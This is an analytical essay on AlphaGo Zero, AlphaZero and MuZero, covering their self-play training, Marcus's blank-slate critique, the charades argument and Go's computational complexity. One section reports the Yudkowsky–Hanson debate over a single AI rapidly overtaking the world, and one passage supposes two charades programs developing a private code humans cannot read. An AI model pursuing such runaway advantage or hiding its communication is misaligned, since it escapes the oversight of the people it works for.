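In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games. It began with random moves and trained only against itself. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues drew a broad conclusion from this result in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, and critics soon asked how much the designers had built in before the learning began.

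### How AlphaGo Zero trains itself

AlphaGo Zero uses one network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. The network takes the current position and the few before it, and returns a probability for every move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$, between −1 and +1, of who will win. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are initially meaningless. Training then improves them in a repeated loop.

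1. At each turn of a game against itself, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It selects moves with nearly the same formula as AlphaGo. At the edge of the tree it relies on the network's $v$ alone and plays no quick games to the end.
2. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. For the first 30 moves the program draws its move at random from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the move it has tried most.
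3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game receives a result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that $\mathbf{p}$ moves closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The winner generates the next 25,000 games.

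The search probabilities are usually better than the network's own because the search looks ahead to where the suggested moves lead. Once the network has learned to match them, it can immediately suggest a move that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better suggestions and improves on them again.

Step 4 reduces a single number, the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

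The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The third penalises large weights $\theta$, which discourages the network from memorising particular games. DeepMind set the constant $c$ in this term to 0.0001.

Suppose a position has three possible moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rates the position at 0.2. The moves receive 400, 1,000 and 200 simulations, so $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, and the player to move eventually wins. The first term is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$ and the second is about 1.13, for a total of 1.77 without the penalty on weights. If training changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.55 and 0.15 and the rating to 0.4, the terms fall to 0.36 and 0.91, which lowers the total to 1.27.

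A network can improve by copying a search that depends on the same network because the rules supply new information. They determine the winner of every game, and searches near the end of a game reach finished positions that can be scored exactly. Once the network evaluates late positions well, searches from earlier positions can use those evaluations.

### Results, and where the extra strength came from

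In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee, and after 72 hours it won the 100-game match against that version under the time limits used in Seoul. It ran on four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games and entered it in a tournament against earlier versions.

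| Program | Learned from human games | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that played Fan Hui | yes | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol | yes | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | no | 4 TPUs | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | not given | 3055 |

AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It had the same network design and training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept AlphaGo's hand-made inputs and quick playouts. Master was 1,119 points ahead of the version that beat Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was 327 points ahead of Master. So most of the improvement did not come from discarding human games.

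Much of AlphaGo Zero's gain in strength came from the design of its network. DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of games to compare designs. Using a residual network, a newer design from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points, and combining move choice and position judgement in one network added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master does not isolate the effect of human games, because the two programs also differed in their inputs and playouts. The experiment shows that human games are unnecessary for superhuman Go, but it is weaker evidence that learning from them holds a program back.

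DeepMind also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. By then AlphaGo Zero had rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and after 19 it showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups would live. It found several standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals did not know. It understood ladders, which are among the first things people learn, only much later in training.

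### The same algorithm in chess and shogi

In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Their program, AlphaZero, used the same network architecture and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. Only the amount of random noise in the search varied, according to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

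In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. At Go it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. But DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs just to generate the training games.

The chess result supports the claim about the method more than another Go result would have. Go suits these networks unusually well because a pattern of stones means much the same wherever it appears, and each move places one stone. Chess is a worse fit because pawns move only forward and a queen can cross the whole board. Stockfish also contained decades of hand-written chess knowledge, none of which AlphaZero used. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as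 the first to show that a game program can be both general and strong.

"General" here describes the training procedure. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that plays chess cannot play Go, so AlphaZero is a particularly good example of what Brundage had called a general approach for building narrow systems.

### What the 2017 paper claimed

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", the AlphaGo Zero paper, concludes that pure reinforcement learning is fully feasible, "even in the most challenging of domains". It says that a program given only the basic rules can reach superhuman level without human examples or guidance. It also says that this takes just a few hours longer than training on expert games and eventually gives much better results. All the evidence for these claims came from Go.

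In the first AlphaGo paper, published in 2016, Silver and colleagues called Go "the most challenging of classic games for artificial intelligence". The 2017 conclusion is broader because it refers to domains without limiting them to games. An earlier passage in the 2017 paper describes the most challenging domains "in terms of human intellect" and gives Go as an example. If the conclusion uses the phrase in the same sense, it claims that the method works in at least one domain that people find extremely hard, which is true.

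One experiment on one game cannot show that the method would work in hard domains generally, though the phrase could also be read that way. The paper's methods section describes the approach more cautiously as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", where zero-sum means that one player's gain is the other's loss. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) were also careful, writing that society might benefit if similar techniques could be applied to "other structured problems", such as protein folding.

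The paper's results and stated scope are sound, but the phrase "most challenging" in its conclusion needs a measure of difficulty, and Go is extreme by only some measures. The number of possible games is enormous, but the rules are short, both players can see the whole board, and the winner is always clear at the end.

### Marcus's objection: this was no blank slate

The paper also said that AlphaGo Zero learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to this description in a January 2018 paper, which calls AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero collectively "AlphaStar". DeepMind later gave that name to an unrelated program for the video game StarCraft II, so readers today can easily think Marcus is discussing the StarCraft program.

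Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, described the thinking of any person, animal or machine as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for the algorithms it starts with, $r$ for the ways it can represent information, $k$ for the knowledge it starts with, and $e$ for its experience. The formula only lists these factors, since Marcus does not say how to measure them or what $f$ is. A true blank slate would have no built-in $r$ or $k$ and only a minimal $a$, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward, so everything else would have to come from $e$.

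Marcus showed that AlphaGo Zero starts with much more than that.

- **Tree search.** The programmers supplied the whole procedure, and the program did not learn it from games.
- **Convolution.** These layers apply the same pattern detector at every point of the board. The network therefore does not have to learn separately that a shape in one corner resembles the same shape in another.
- **Board symmetries.** A rotated or mirrored Go position is equivalent to the original. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight versions of each position and picked one of them at random whenever it evaluated a position during search.
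- **The rules and the board.** The program knew the legal moves, the result of each move and how to score a finished game, and it received the position as a grid of 19 by 19 points.

Like Brundage before him, Marcus noted that the designers already knew Go well. Fan Hui was one of the paper's seventeen authors, and ten of them had worked on the first AlphaGo paper.

DeepMind disclosed all of this. The methods section lists the rules, the scoring system, the grid and the symmetries as AlphaGo Zero's domain knowledge. The list omits tree search, which is a general procedure and contains no facts about Go. The two sides therefore agree about what the program contains but disagree about what to call it. AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge of how to play Go well, but it had so much built-in structure that "tabula rasa" is a poor description of it.

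Marcus went further and argued that the program succeeded partly because of this structure. He compared it with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had no rules, no symmetries and no tree search. He suspected, without offering evidence, that DeepMind had tried that system on Go and kept quiet about its failure. But he was probably right that an Atari-style learner without search would have played Go much worse. DeepMind's own researchers wrote two years later that methods of this kind were far from the best in chess and Go.

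Marcus also complained that DeepMind's programs were inflexible. People can play on a board of a different size, try to lose on purpose, say whether a position is symmetrical, and quickly learn the rules of a new game. He wrote that the programs could do none of this without retraining or reprogramming. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), which examines whether contests between people and game programs are fair, also points out that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero cannot learn the rules or the idea of tree search, as people can.

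He also doubted that the methods would work far beyond games like Go. He expected them to work on other two-player games with no chance and no hidden information, but perhaps not on games such as Diplomacy or charades, which require theory of mind.

### What later programs removed

Silver and colleagues did not build Go's symmetries into AlphaZero, and it still beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero, which used them. This answers part of the objection. Marcus noted that DeepMind had left the symmetries out for chess, where they do not hold, and took this as another case of people choosing the right structure for each game, but they were left out for Go as well. The symmetries are therefore unnecessary, though they may still reduce the training needed. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, more than four times as many as AlphaGo Zero, so extra experience may have made up for the missing knowledge.

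MuZero, which DeepMind published in November 2019, removed a more important item, the rules that AlphaZero's search uses to work out the board after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero replaced them in the search with three learned functions.

1. The first turns the board or the game screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state.
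2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and any points scored.
3. The third takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and an estimate of the final outcome, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search uses the second function to look ahead. During training, MuZero follows recorded games five moves at a time and adjusts all three functions together, so that the predicted points, outcomes and move probabilities match the recorded results and the choices of the search. The hidden state only has to contain what is useful for choosing moves, and doesn't need to allow MuZero to reconstruct the board.

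MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them. Marcus had noted that nobody had reported trying AlphaGo's methods on Atari, and he had predicted that covering both kinds of game would take a broader set of built-in machinery than either system had. He was partly right, since MuZero does have an extra component, the learned model, but it needs less knowledge of each game. His view that tree search would add little on Atari also held up fairly well, since longer searches helped much less there than in Go.

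MuZero learns "without knowing the rules" only in a limited sense. Its training games take place inside a program that applies the rules, produces the next position and reports the score, and somebody has to write that program. MuZero also keeps the tree search and the convolutional layers. It works out the rules from an enormous amount of play, whereas Good could explain them to New Scientist's readers in a few columns. MuZero therefore answers the objection that the search needs the rules in advance, but not the objection that people can learn a new game quickly. Schrittwieser and colleagues also note that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

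The complaint about board size applies to a design choice, because the method does not depend on a single fixed size. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, plays on several sizes. It still cannot discuss a position or learn another game from a description, and other researchers later trained opponents that exploit its weaknesses.

KataGo also supports Marcus's argument in a way he did not mention. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 50 compared with similar programs, and some of the reduction came from techniques specific to Go. For example, KataGo's network also learns to predict who will own each point of the board at the end, so it learns from the final ownership of hundreds of points in each game as well as from who won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports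 that KataGo uses these predictions only to speed up training, never to choose moves.

DeepMind removed human games, hand-made inputs, symmetries and finally the rules, and the programs did not get weaker. This counts against the idea that a strong player needs built-in knowledge of its particular game, though KataGo shows that such knowledge can still greatly reduce the computation needed for learning. DeepMind never removed tree search or convolution, so these programs don't show whether a learner could do without them.

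### How many games it takes

The clearest difference between these programs and people is how many games they need to learn. Lee Sedol has probably played about 50,000 games in his life, according to one estimate, or between four and five a day for thirty years. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million, almost a hundred times as many.

AlphaGo Zero learned faster than any person, but it needed far more games to do so. At a steady pace, it would have played its first 50,000 games, about Lee's lifetime total, in about 45 minutes. After three hours it had played roughly 200,000 and was still greedily trying to capture stones, like a beginner.

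The comparison is not quite fair to the program, because Lee also had teachers, books and the recorded games of earlier professionals, and already knew a great deal about the world when he first saw a Go board. But this is largely Marcus's point. People come to a new task with knowledge and help that AlphaGo Zero mostly had to replace with practice. A robot cannot practise millions of times as a Go program can, so the number of attempts a method needs affects how widely it can be used.

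*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of authors from two leading machine learning conferences. One question addressed this gap by asking when a program would beat the best Go players after training only on as many games as those players had played. The question put Lee's total at 50,000 games and AlphaGo's at probably a hundred million. The 42 people who answered gave a median of 17.6 years, or about 2034. Respondents expected a program to beat the best StarCraft players in only six years.

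The date depends on how one combines the survey answers. For outperforming professional testers on all Atari games, Grace and colleagues gave a median of 8.8 years, which means 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a follow-up survey from 2019, combined the 2016 answers differently and got late 2033 for the same milestone. It also found that by January 2022 researchers had reached only two of the 2016 survey's milestones, those for Atari and poker, and had not yet reached the one for Go. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a larger survey, included the same comparison between Lee and AlphaGo in its questions.

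The question also leaves a loophole, because it limits the number of games but not the amount of computing per game. A program could play 50,000 games and use months of computing on every position. One version of MuZero goes partway toward this by searching old games again with its latest network, so it can learn more without playing new games. This version reached a median score about seven times that of human testers after 200 million frames of each Atari game, which is still about 39 days of continuous play.

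### Yudkowsky and Hanson on simple designs

AlphaGo Zero also revived an older argument about how general machine intelligence might arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long argued that one AI system might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario he calls "foom". The economist Robin Hanson thought this unlikely. He expected broad ability to require many parts and a lot of accumulated knowledge, which many companies would build up over time.

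In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the new program was evidence for his side of the debate. DeepMind had built a stronger player by discarding all the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries. It had done this alone, with a simple design and without buying specialised parts from suppliers. In about two years, machines had gone from losing to professionals to being far beyond them. He agreed that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but he thought narrow AI should not look like this if progress towards general intelligence had to be slow and specific to each domain.

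Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple and general tools that outperform people at specific tasks. Sorting algorithms put lists in order, for example, and linear regression makes predictions from data in many fields. He counted AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of these tools, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. He thought the relevant evidence would come from systems with broad abilities, such as the human brain, and that one more narrow success is weak evidence about them.

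I think Hanson is mostly right that AlphaGo Zero is only weak evidence that general intelligence has a simple design. Go has short rules and a clear winner, so a simple program might well master it even if general intelligence needs thousands of separate parts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that general intelligence has a simple design. If they think a program like AlphaGo Zero had an 80% chance of mastering Go if the design is simple and a 60% chance if it isn't, its success should raise their estimate to about 57%.

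But Hanson was too quick to treat the program as just another tool on the list. Designers of chess programs had spent decades adding special rules, and two months after the exchange AlphaZero beat the best of those programs without using any such rules. MuZero later extended nearly the same design to video games. If strong performance usually came from accumulating specialised parts, this sequence should be rare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system were among the things that could change his view of intelligence. DeepMind's two changes to the network, each of which added about 600 Elo points, look like such innovations, though only within Go.

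Yudkowsky's argument about human knowledge is his weakest. AlphaGo Zero could discard centuries of Go theory because the rules fully determine the game, and a computer can work out their consequences by playing. Nobody can derive a drug's side effects or a customer's habits from a set of rules. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and answered that an AI might also absorb such facts very quickly. That may be true, but AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence for it because it never had to learn a fact about the world.

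The claim that one laboratory had pulled ahead also needs qualifying. DeepMind relied on outside work, taking its network design from image recognition and its search from earlier Go programs. Outsiders soon stopped needing resources on DeepMind's scale. ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that copied AlphaZero, had needed thousands of GPUs for two weeks. By 2019 Wu could train KataGo to surpass it in 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs.

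## The charades argument: what is hard for people and what is hard for machines

DeepMind's 2017 conclusion about "the most challenging of domains" leaves open how to measure difficulty. The best-known objection to it uses charades, a party game in which one player silently acts out a word or title for teammates to guess. Children can play charades after a minute's explanation, but it requires abilities that AlphaGo and its successors did not have. Critics concluded that people had been wrong to judge progress in AI by how hard a task is for a person.

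### What Marcus and Mitchell each claimed

Marcus brought up charades in 2018, in the same paper that disputed that AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate. He wrote that Go is "challenging in some ways, but not all", because it demands pattern recognition and tree search, and he gave three examples of games that demand other things. Civilization, a computer game in which players build societies, requires them to make decisions under uncertainty, design transport networks and weigh trade-offs such as arms against agriculture. Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, requires players to form coalitions. That takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows, believes or intends. Charades also requires theory of mind, along with acting and language.

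In this passage Marcus wanted to show how little one can conclude from success at Go. He did not rank the games or write that charades is easy for people. He accepted that AlphaZero's mechanisms might well be enough for other games that share five properties with Go: two players, full knowledge of the position, no chance, separate moves, and a gain for one side that is always a loss for the other. He expected the mechanisms to work less well the less a task resembled these games.

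The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted DeepMind's phrase in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and asked "Challenging for whom?" She credited Marcus with the observation that some games, such as charades, are easy for humans but much more challenging than Go for AI systems. She wrote that the abilities charades needs were "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today". The list of abilities comes from Marcus, but the ranking of charades as harder than Go for AI is Mitchell's own.

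DeepMind had partly answered Mitchell's question in advance with the phrase "in terms of human intellect", but that answer gives up the claim she was attacking. If "challenging" means challenging for people, the phrase does not show that the remaining problems are easier for a machine.

The two versions also need different evidence. Marcus's version requires only that charades calls for something Go does not. Mitchell's ranking requires evidence about how far machines were from playing charades, and it could become false as machines improve.

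### The argument in steps

Mitchell did not set out her reasoning as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

1. People find it very hard to play Go well, and they find charades easy.
2. Charades requires acting, language and theory of mind, and Go requires none of these.
3. In 2021 machines played Go better than any person, but they did not have the abilities in step 2 to the degree that charades requires.
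4. So charades was harder than Go for the machines of 2021.
5. So a task that people find harder can be easier for machines.
6. So the fact that people find Go very hard gives no reason to think that a machine which masters it will soon manage the things people find easy.

General intelligence includes many things that people find easy, such as following a conversation or crossing a busy room. Step 6 therefore rules out the popular argument that machines must be close to general intelligence because AlphaGo has mastered Go, one of the hardest things people do.

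Someone could accept this argument and still think, for reasons unrelated to how hard Go is for people, that AlphaGo's way of learning would work on very different tasks. Marcus's version is more useful against that claim, because he concludes directly from step 2 that a method that is enough for Go might lack something charades needs.

### What makes Go suitable for a machine

Each of Marcus's five properties makes a program easier to design. Both players see the whole board, so the program never has to infer anything hidden. Because there are no dice or cards, each move leads to exactly one new position, and the program can look ahead without averaging over random outcomes. Moves are discrete, so the network can give a probability to each option, at most 361 points and a pass. With only two players and strictly opposed interests, one number describes how good a position is for both of them,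 and the search can be based on the opponent choosing whatever is worst for the program.

Go also suits DeepMind's convolutional networks, partly because the same patterns recur across the board. Silver and colleagues noted that the rules of Go depend on liberties, the empty points next to a stone or group, and the networks likewise process each point together with its neighbours. Marcus added, however, that a pattern near the edge can mean something different from the same pattern in the middle.

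Machines can still play a game well when it lacks one of these properties. In Quanta Magazine (2018), Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that most AI researchers had neglected hidden information, although most real-world strategic interactions involve it. Brown and his adviser Tuomas Sandholm had built Libratus, a program that beat four professionals at a two-player form of poker in January 2017. Poker players can't see their opponent's cards, but the cards come from a known deck, the rules fix what each player may do, and the score is counted in chips. In charades, the hidden information includes what other people are thinking.

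Suppose a player draws the title *The Old Man and the Sea*. She mimes opening a book and holds up six fingers for the number of words. Then she leans on an imaginary stick and strokes a long beard. Someone calls out "grandfather", which is close, so she beckons for more until someone says "old man". Next she makes waves with her hands and hauls on a fishing line, and a teammate shouts "Moby-Dick". The player has to work out that her teammate has understood the sea and the hunt, but is thinking of a whale and has forgotten the old man. So she repeats the stick and beard, and then the waves.

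| | One move of Go | One round of charades |
|---|---|---|
| What the player starts with | The complete position | A title, and what she knows about her teammates |
| Options | At most 362 | Any series of gestures, postures and expressions |
| Effect of an action | Exactly one new position, which the rules determine | Depends on what the teammates make of it |
| Hidden information | None | The guessers cannot see the title, and the player cannot see their thoughts |
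| Knowledge from outside the game | None | Books, films, old age, fishing, common gestures |
| Sign of success | The rules decide the winner when the game ends | Someone says the right title |
| Practice | Millions of games against itself | Rounds with people who guess |

The last row may matter most for AlphaGo's method. A Go program can be its own opponent because the rules decide the winner whoever is playing. Two copies of a charades program could also practise together, but they might settle on a private code in which a raised left arm means *The Old Man and the Sea*. They would then guess correctly every time, but no person would understand them. To prevent this, the designers would need human guessers or a good model of how people guess, and building such a model is a large part of the problem.

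Human guessers are slow. If a round takes one minute, a single group playing day and night would need more than nine years to play 4.9 million rounds, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Recordings of people playing charades would help, just as records of human games helped the first AlphaGo, but the program could no longer improve just by generating its own practice.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, made a similar point at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2018. According to VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis*, he called board games "quite easy in some ways" because their transition model, which predicts the state that follows each action, is well specified and easy to learn. He considered three-dimensional environments and the real world much trickier to work out. A transition model for Go only has to add a stone and remove any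 captured ones, while one for charades would have to predict what a teammate will think after seeing a gesture.

The qualification "in some ways" matters. Hassabis said it was easy to predict the consequences of a move, which is different from choosing a good one. VentureBeat reports that AlphaZero needed about 700,000 training steps of 4,096 board positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions. Hassabis also said DeepMind had no system that could efficiently transfer knowledge from one domain to the next. In a later interview with CMSWire, he called games "a lot easier than the messy real world" and said it remained to be seen whether techniques like AlphaZero's would carry over.

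### Why people misjudge difficulty

Mitchell uses charades to illustrate a general mistake, the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had said instead that "easy things are hard". People do many things without much thought, such as making sense of a scene, carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. Mitchell thought these had proved harder for machines than difficult mathematics, chess, Go or translation between hundreds of languages.

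This is a form of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movements for up to a billion years, so the human brain has large, highly developed systems for them, which work mostly without our noticing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec believed people had not yet mastered it. On this account, how hard a task feels depends on how well the brain is equipped for it, and may have little to do with how much computation it needs. Most people need a pencil and a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers but can recognise a friend across the street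 without effort, even though the multiplication takes far less computation.

Minsky added that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People cannot observe the work that goes into perception, so they tend to assume there is little of it. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) suggests that this is why calculus seems hard to us, while riding a bike or appreciating a joke seems easy. Experts have made the same mistake. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon's view that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother". A researcher who believed this would not study most of what the guessers do in charades.

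The evolutionary account only partly fits charades. Reading a posture or a facial expression is an old ability, but language is much newer than vision, and book titles are newer still. Charades probably also seems easy because children have done most of the training before they first play. They have spent years talking, gesturing and working out what other people mean, while very little in their daily lives is practice for Go.

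Go is also an awkward example of the paradox. Moravec's examples of easy tasks for computers were intelligence tests and checkers, but Go was hard for both people and machines, and it remained so for decades after chess programs had become strong. Go programs were held back because they couldn't match the judgements that good players make at a glance, which are closer to perception than to step-by-step reasoning. The networks that finally made such judgements possible used a design from image recognition. Machines therefore mastered Go partly by getting better at something people find easy, though AlphaGo could do it only for patterns of stones.

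In 2016 the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng proposed a rule that almost reverses Moravec's. He said that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Mitchell thinks Ng vastly underestimated how complex unconscious thought is. Ng's rule works reasonably well for Go, where a player can see at a glance which moves look promising. It works less well for charades, where a guesser may recognize an old man with a stick in less than a second, but only because she knows a great deal about old men, sticks and how people play charades.

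### Whether Go was a first step

Mitchell uses the term "first-step fallacy" for the idea that mastering Go is a step in the right direction, even if the game is a poor measure of how far AI has come. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. According to Dreyfus, the mistake is to imagine a continuum that ends in AI, on which any improvement in a program counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey got slightly closer, but it could never reach the moon by climbing taller trees.

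This objection goes further than the charades argument. Dreyfus doubted that progress on tasks like Go leads to tasks like charades, whereas someone could accept that charades is harder for machines and still think it is a later stage of the same progress. He thought efforts to extend narrow successes kept running into the same unexpected obstacle, the lack of common sense, and Mitchell agrees. If they are right, a victory at Go hardly supports the claim about the timetable, because nobody can say how much closer it brings machines to general intelligence.

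But calling something a first-step fallacy does not show that a particular advance leads nowhere. Some advances really are first steps, and the monkey analogy works only because everyone already knows that trees do not reach the moon. Mitchell lists Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as systems that people had hailed as first steps. Deep Blue fits her point well, because the special knowledge in its evaluation function had little use outside chess. GPT-3 fits it much less well today than in 2021, because later language models can do a far wider range of tasks. Whether AlphaGo was a first step depends on how useful its methods proved in other fields.

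### What "hard" means in complexity theory

How hard a task is for people depends on human brains and upbringing and changes slowly, while how hard it is for machines depends on the hardware, data and methods available at the time and can change within a few years. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, defines difficulty independently of the player and the date, by how quickly the work of solving a problem exactly must grow as the problem gets bigger.

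For a game, the problem is to take any position and decide whether the player to move can force a win. This means deciding whether a statement of the following form is true:

$$\exists m_1\ \forall m_2\ \exists m_3\ \forall m_4 \ldots \ \text{the first player wins}$$

In words, there is a move $m_1$ such that for every reply $m_2$ there is a further move $m_3$, and so on until the first player wins. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) explains that studying this question requires allowing boards of any size, because the theory is about how difficulty grows with board size.

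Researchers sort such problems into classes according to the resources they need. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. EXPTIME allows running time to grow exponentially, so it may double with each small increase in size. EXPSPACE allows memory to grow exponentially. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it quickly. A fast method for a complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class.

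*Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) traces how researchers classified the famous board games by computational complexity. A 1979 paper defined abstract games in which players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and proved that these games are EXPTIME-complete. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved the same of chess in 1981, and Robson proved it of Go in 1983 and checkers in 1984.

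The first half of such a proof shows that Go belongs to EXPTIME by giving a method that solves it in exponential time. A program can list every possible position on an $n$ by $n$ board, starting from at most $3^{n^2}$ arrangements of stones, since each point is empty, black or white. It then works backwards from finished games, marking a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes.

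The other half is much harder. The proof must show how to turn any instance of a problem known to be EXPTIME-complete into a Go position that Black can win exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes. It does this by arranging stones to reproduce the problem's logic. A fast method for Go would therefore solve the original problem quickly too, and mathematicians have proved that no fast method for all EXPTIME problems can exist.

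Robson proved that every method of solving Go exactly on boards of any size takes exponential time in the worst case. Most claims that a problem is hard depend on an unproven assumption, such as the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, but Robson's result does not. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, describe such theorems as one of the few types of true lower bound in complexity theory.

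The result depends on the rules about repetition. Japanese rules have only the basic ko rule, so with three kos on the board the same positions can repeat forever. Professional games occasionally end without a result for this reason. Chinese rules forbid repeating any earlier position. That makes the game finite, but it can make perfect play harder to work out, because whether a move is legal depends on every position that came before.

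| Game, on a board of any size | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Hex, Othello | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess and checkers, with a draw after too many moves without progress | PSPACE-complete |
| Deciding whether a ladder in Go works | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess and checkers without such a limit | EXPTIME-complete |
| Go under Japanese rules | EXPTIME-complete |
| Chess and checkers with a ban on repeated positions | EXPSPACE-complete |
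| Go under Chinese rules, with a compact record of earlier positions | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go under Chinese rules, from the position alone | unknown |

Bläser and Czerner proved the result for Chinese rules in a version of the problem that includes a small logical circuit for checking whether any given position has already occurred. Without this circuit, the question Robson raised in the 1980s is still open.

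Chess and checkers with a ban on repetition are therefore the formally harder games, assuming that EXPSPACE contains problems outside EXPTIME. Specialists expect that it does, but nobody has proved it.

Complexity classes describe only what happens as the board grows without limit, so they don't rank the 19 by 19 game that people play. A board of that size has at most $3^{361}$, or about $10^{172}$, arrangements of stones. That is far too many to store, but it is finite, so in principle a finite table could list the best move for every situation. Complexity theory therefore treats any problem of fixed size as trivial, including chess on 64 squares and Go on 361 points.

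Complexity results are a poor guide to practical difficulty. Robson's theorem puts Go under Japanese rules in the same complexity class as checkers, which Moravec considered comparatively easy for computers in 1988. Deciding whether a ladder works is PSPACE-complete, yet a beginner can follow one across a real board with a finger. Robson's theorem also concerns perfect play from the worst possible position, whereas AlphaGo only had to play better than people from positions that arise in ordinary games.

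Charades can't be placed in the table because classifying it would require an exact definition of an input and a correct answer, and whether a mime of an old man is good enough depends on who is watching. Complexity theory therefore doesn't support either DeepMind's description of Go as the most challenging of domains or Mitchell's claim that charades is more challenging. Her comparison has to rest on how people and machines perform.

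### Whether the comparison is fair

The argument seems to set different standards for the two games, which makes performance at them hard to compare. The machine beat one of the best Go players in the world, but at charades it is only supposed to keep up with a child at a party. A child can also play Go badly after a short lesson, and few adults could mime at a professional level. At equal levels of skill, Go may not be much harder for people than charades, which undermines step 1.

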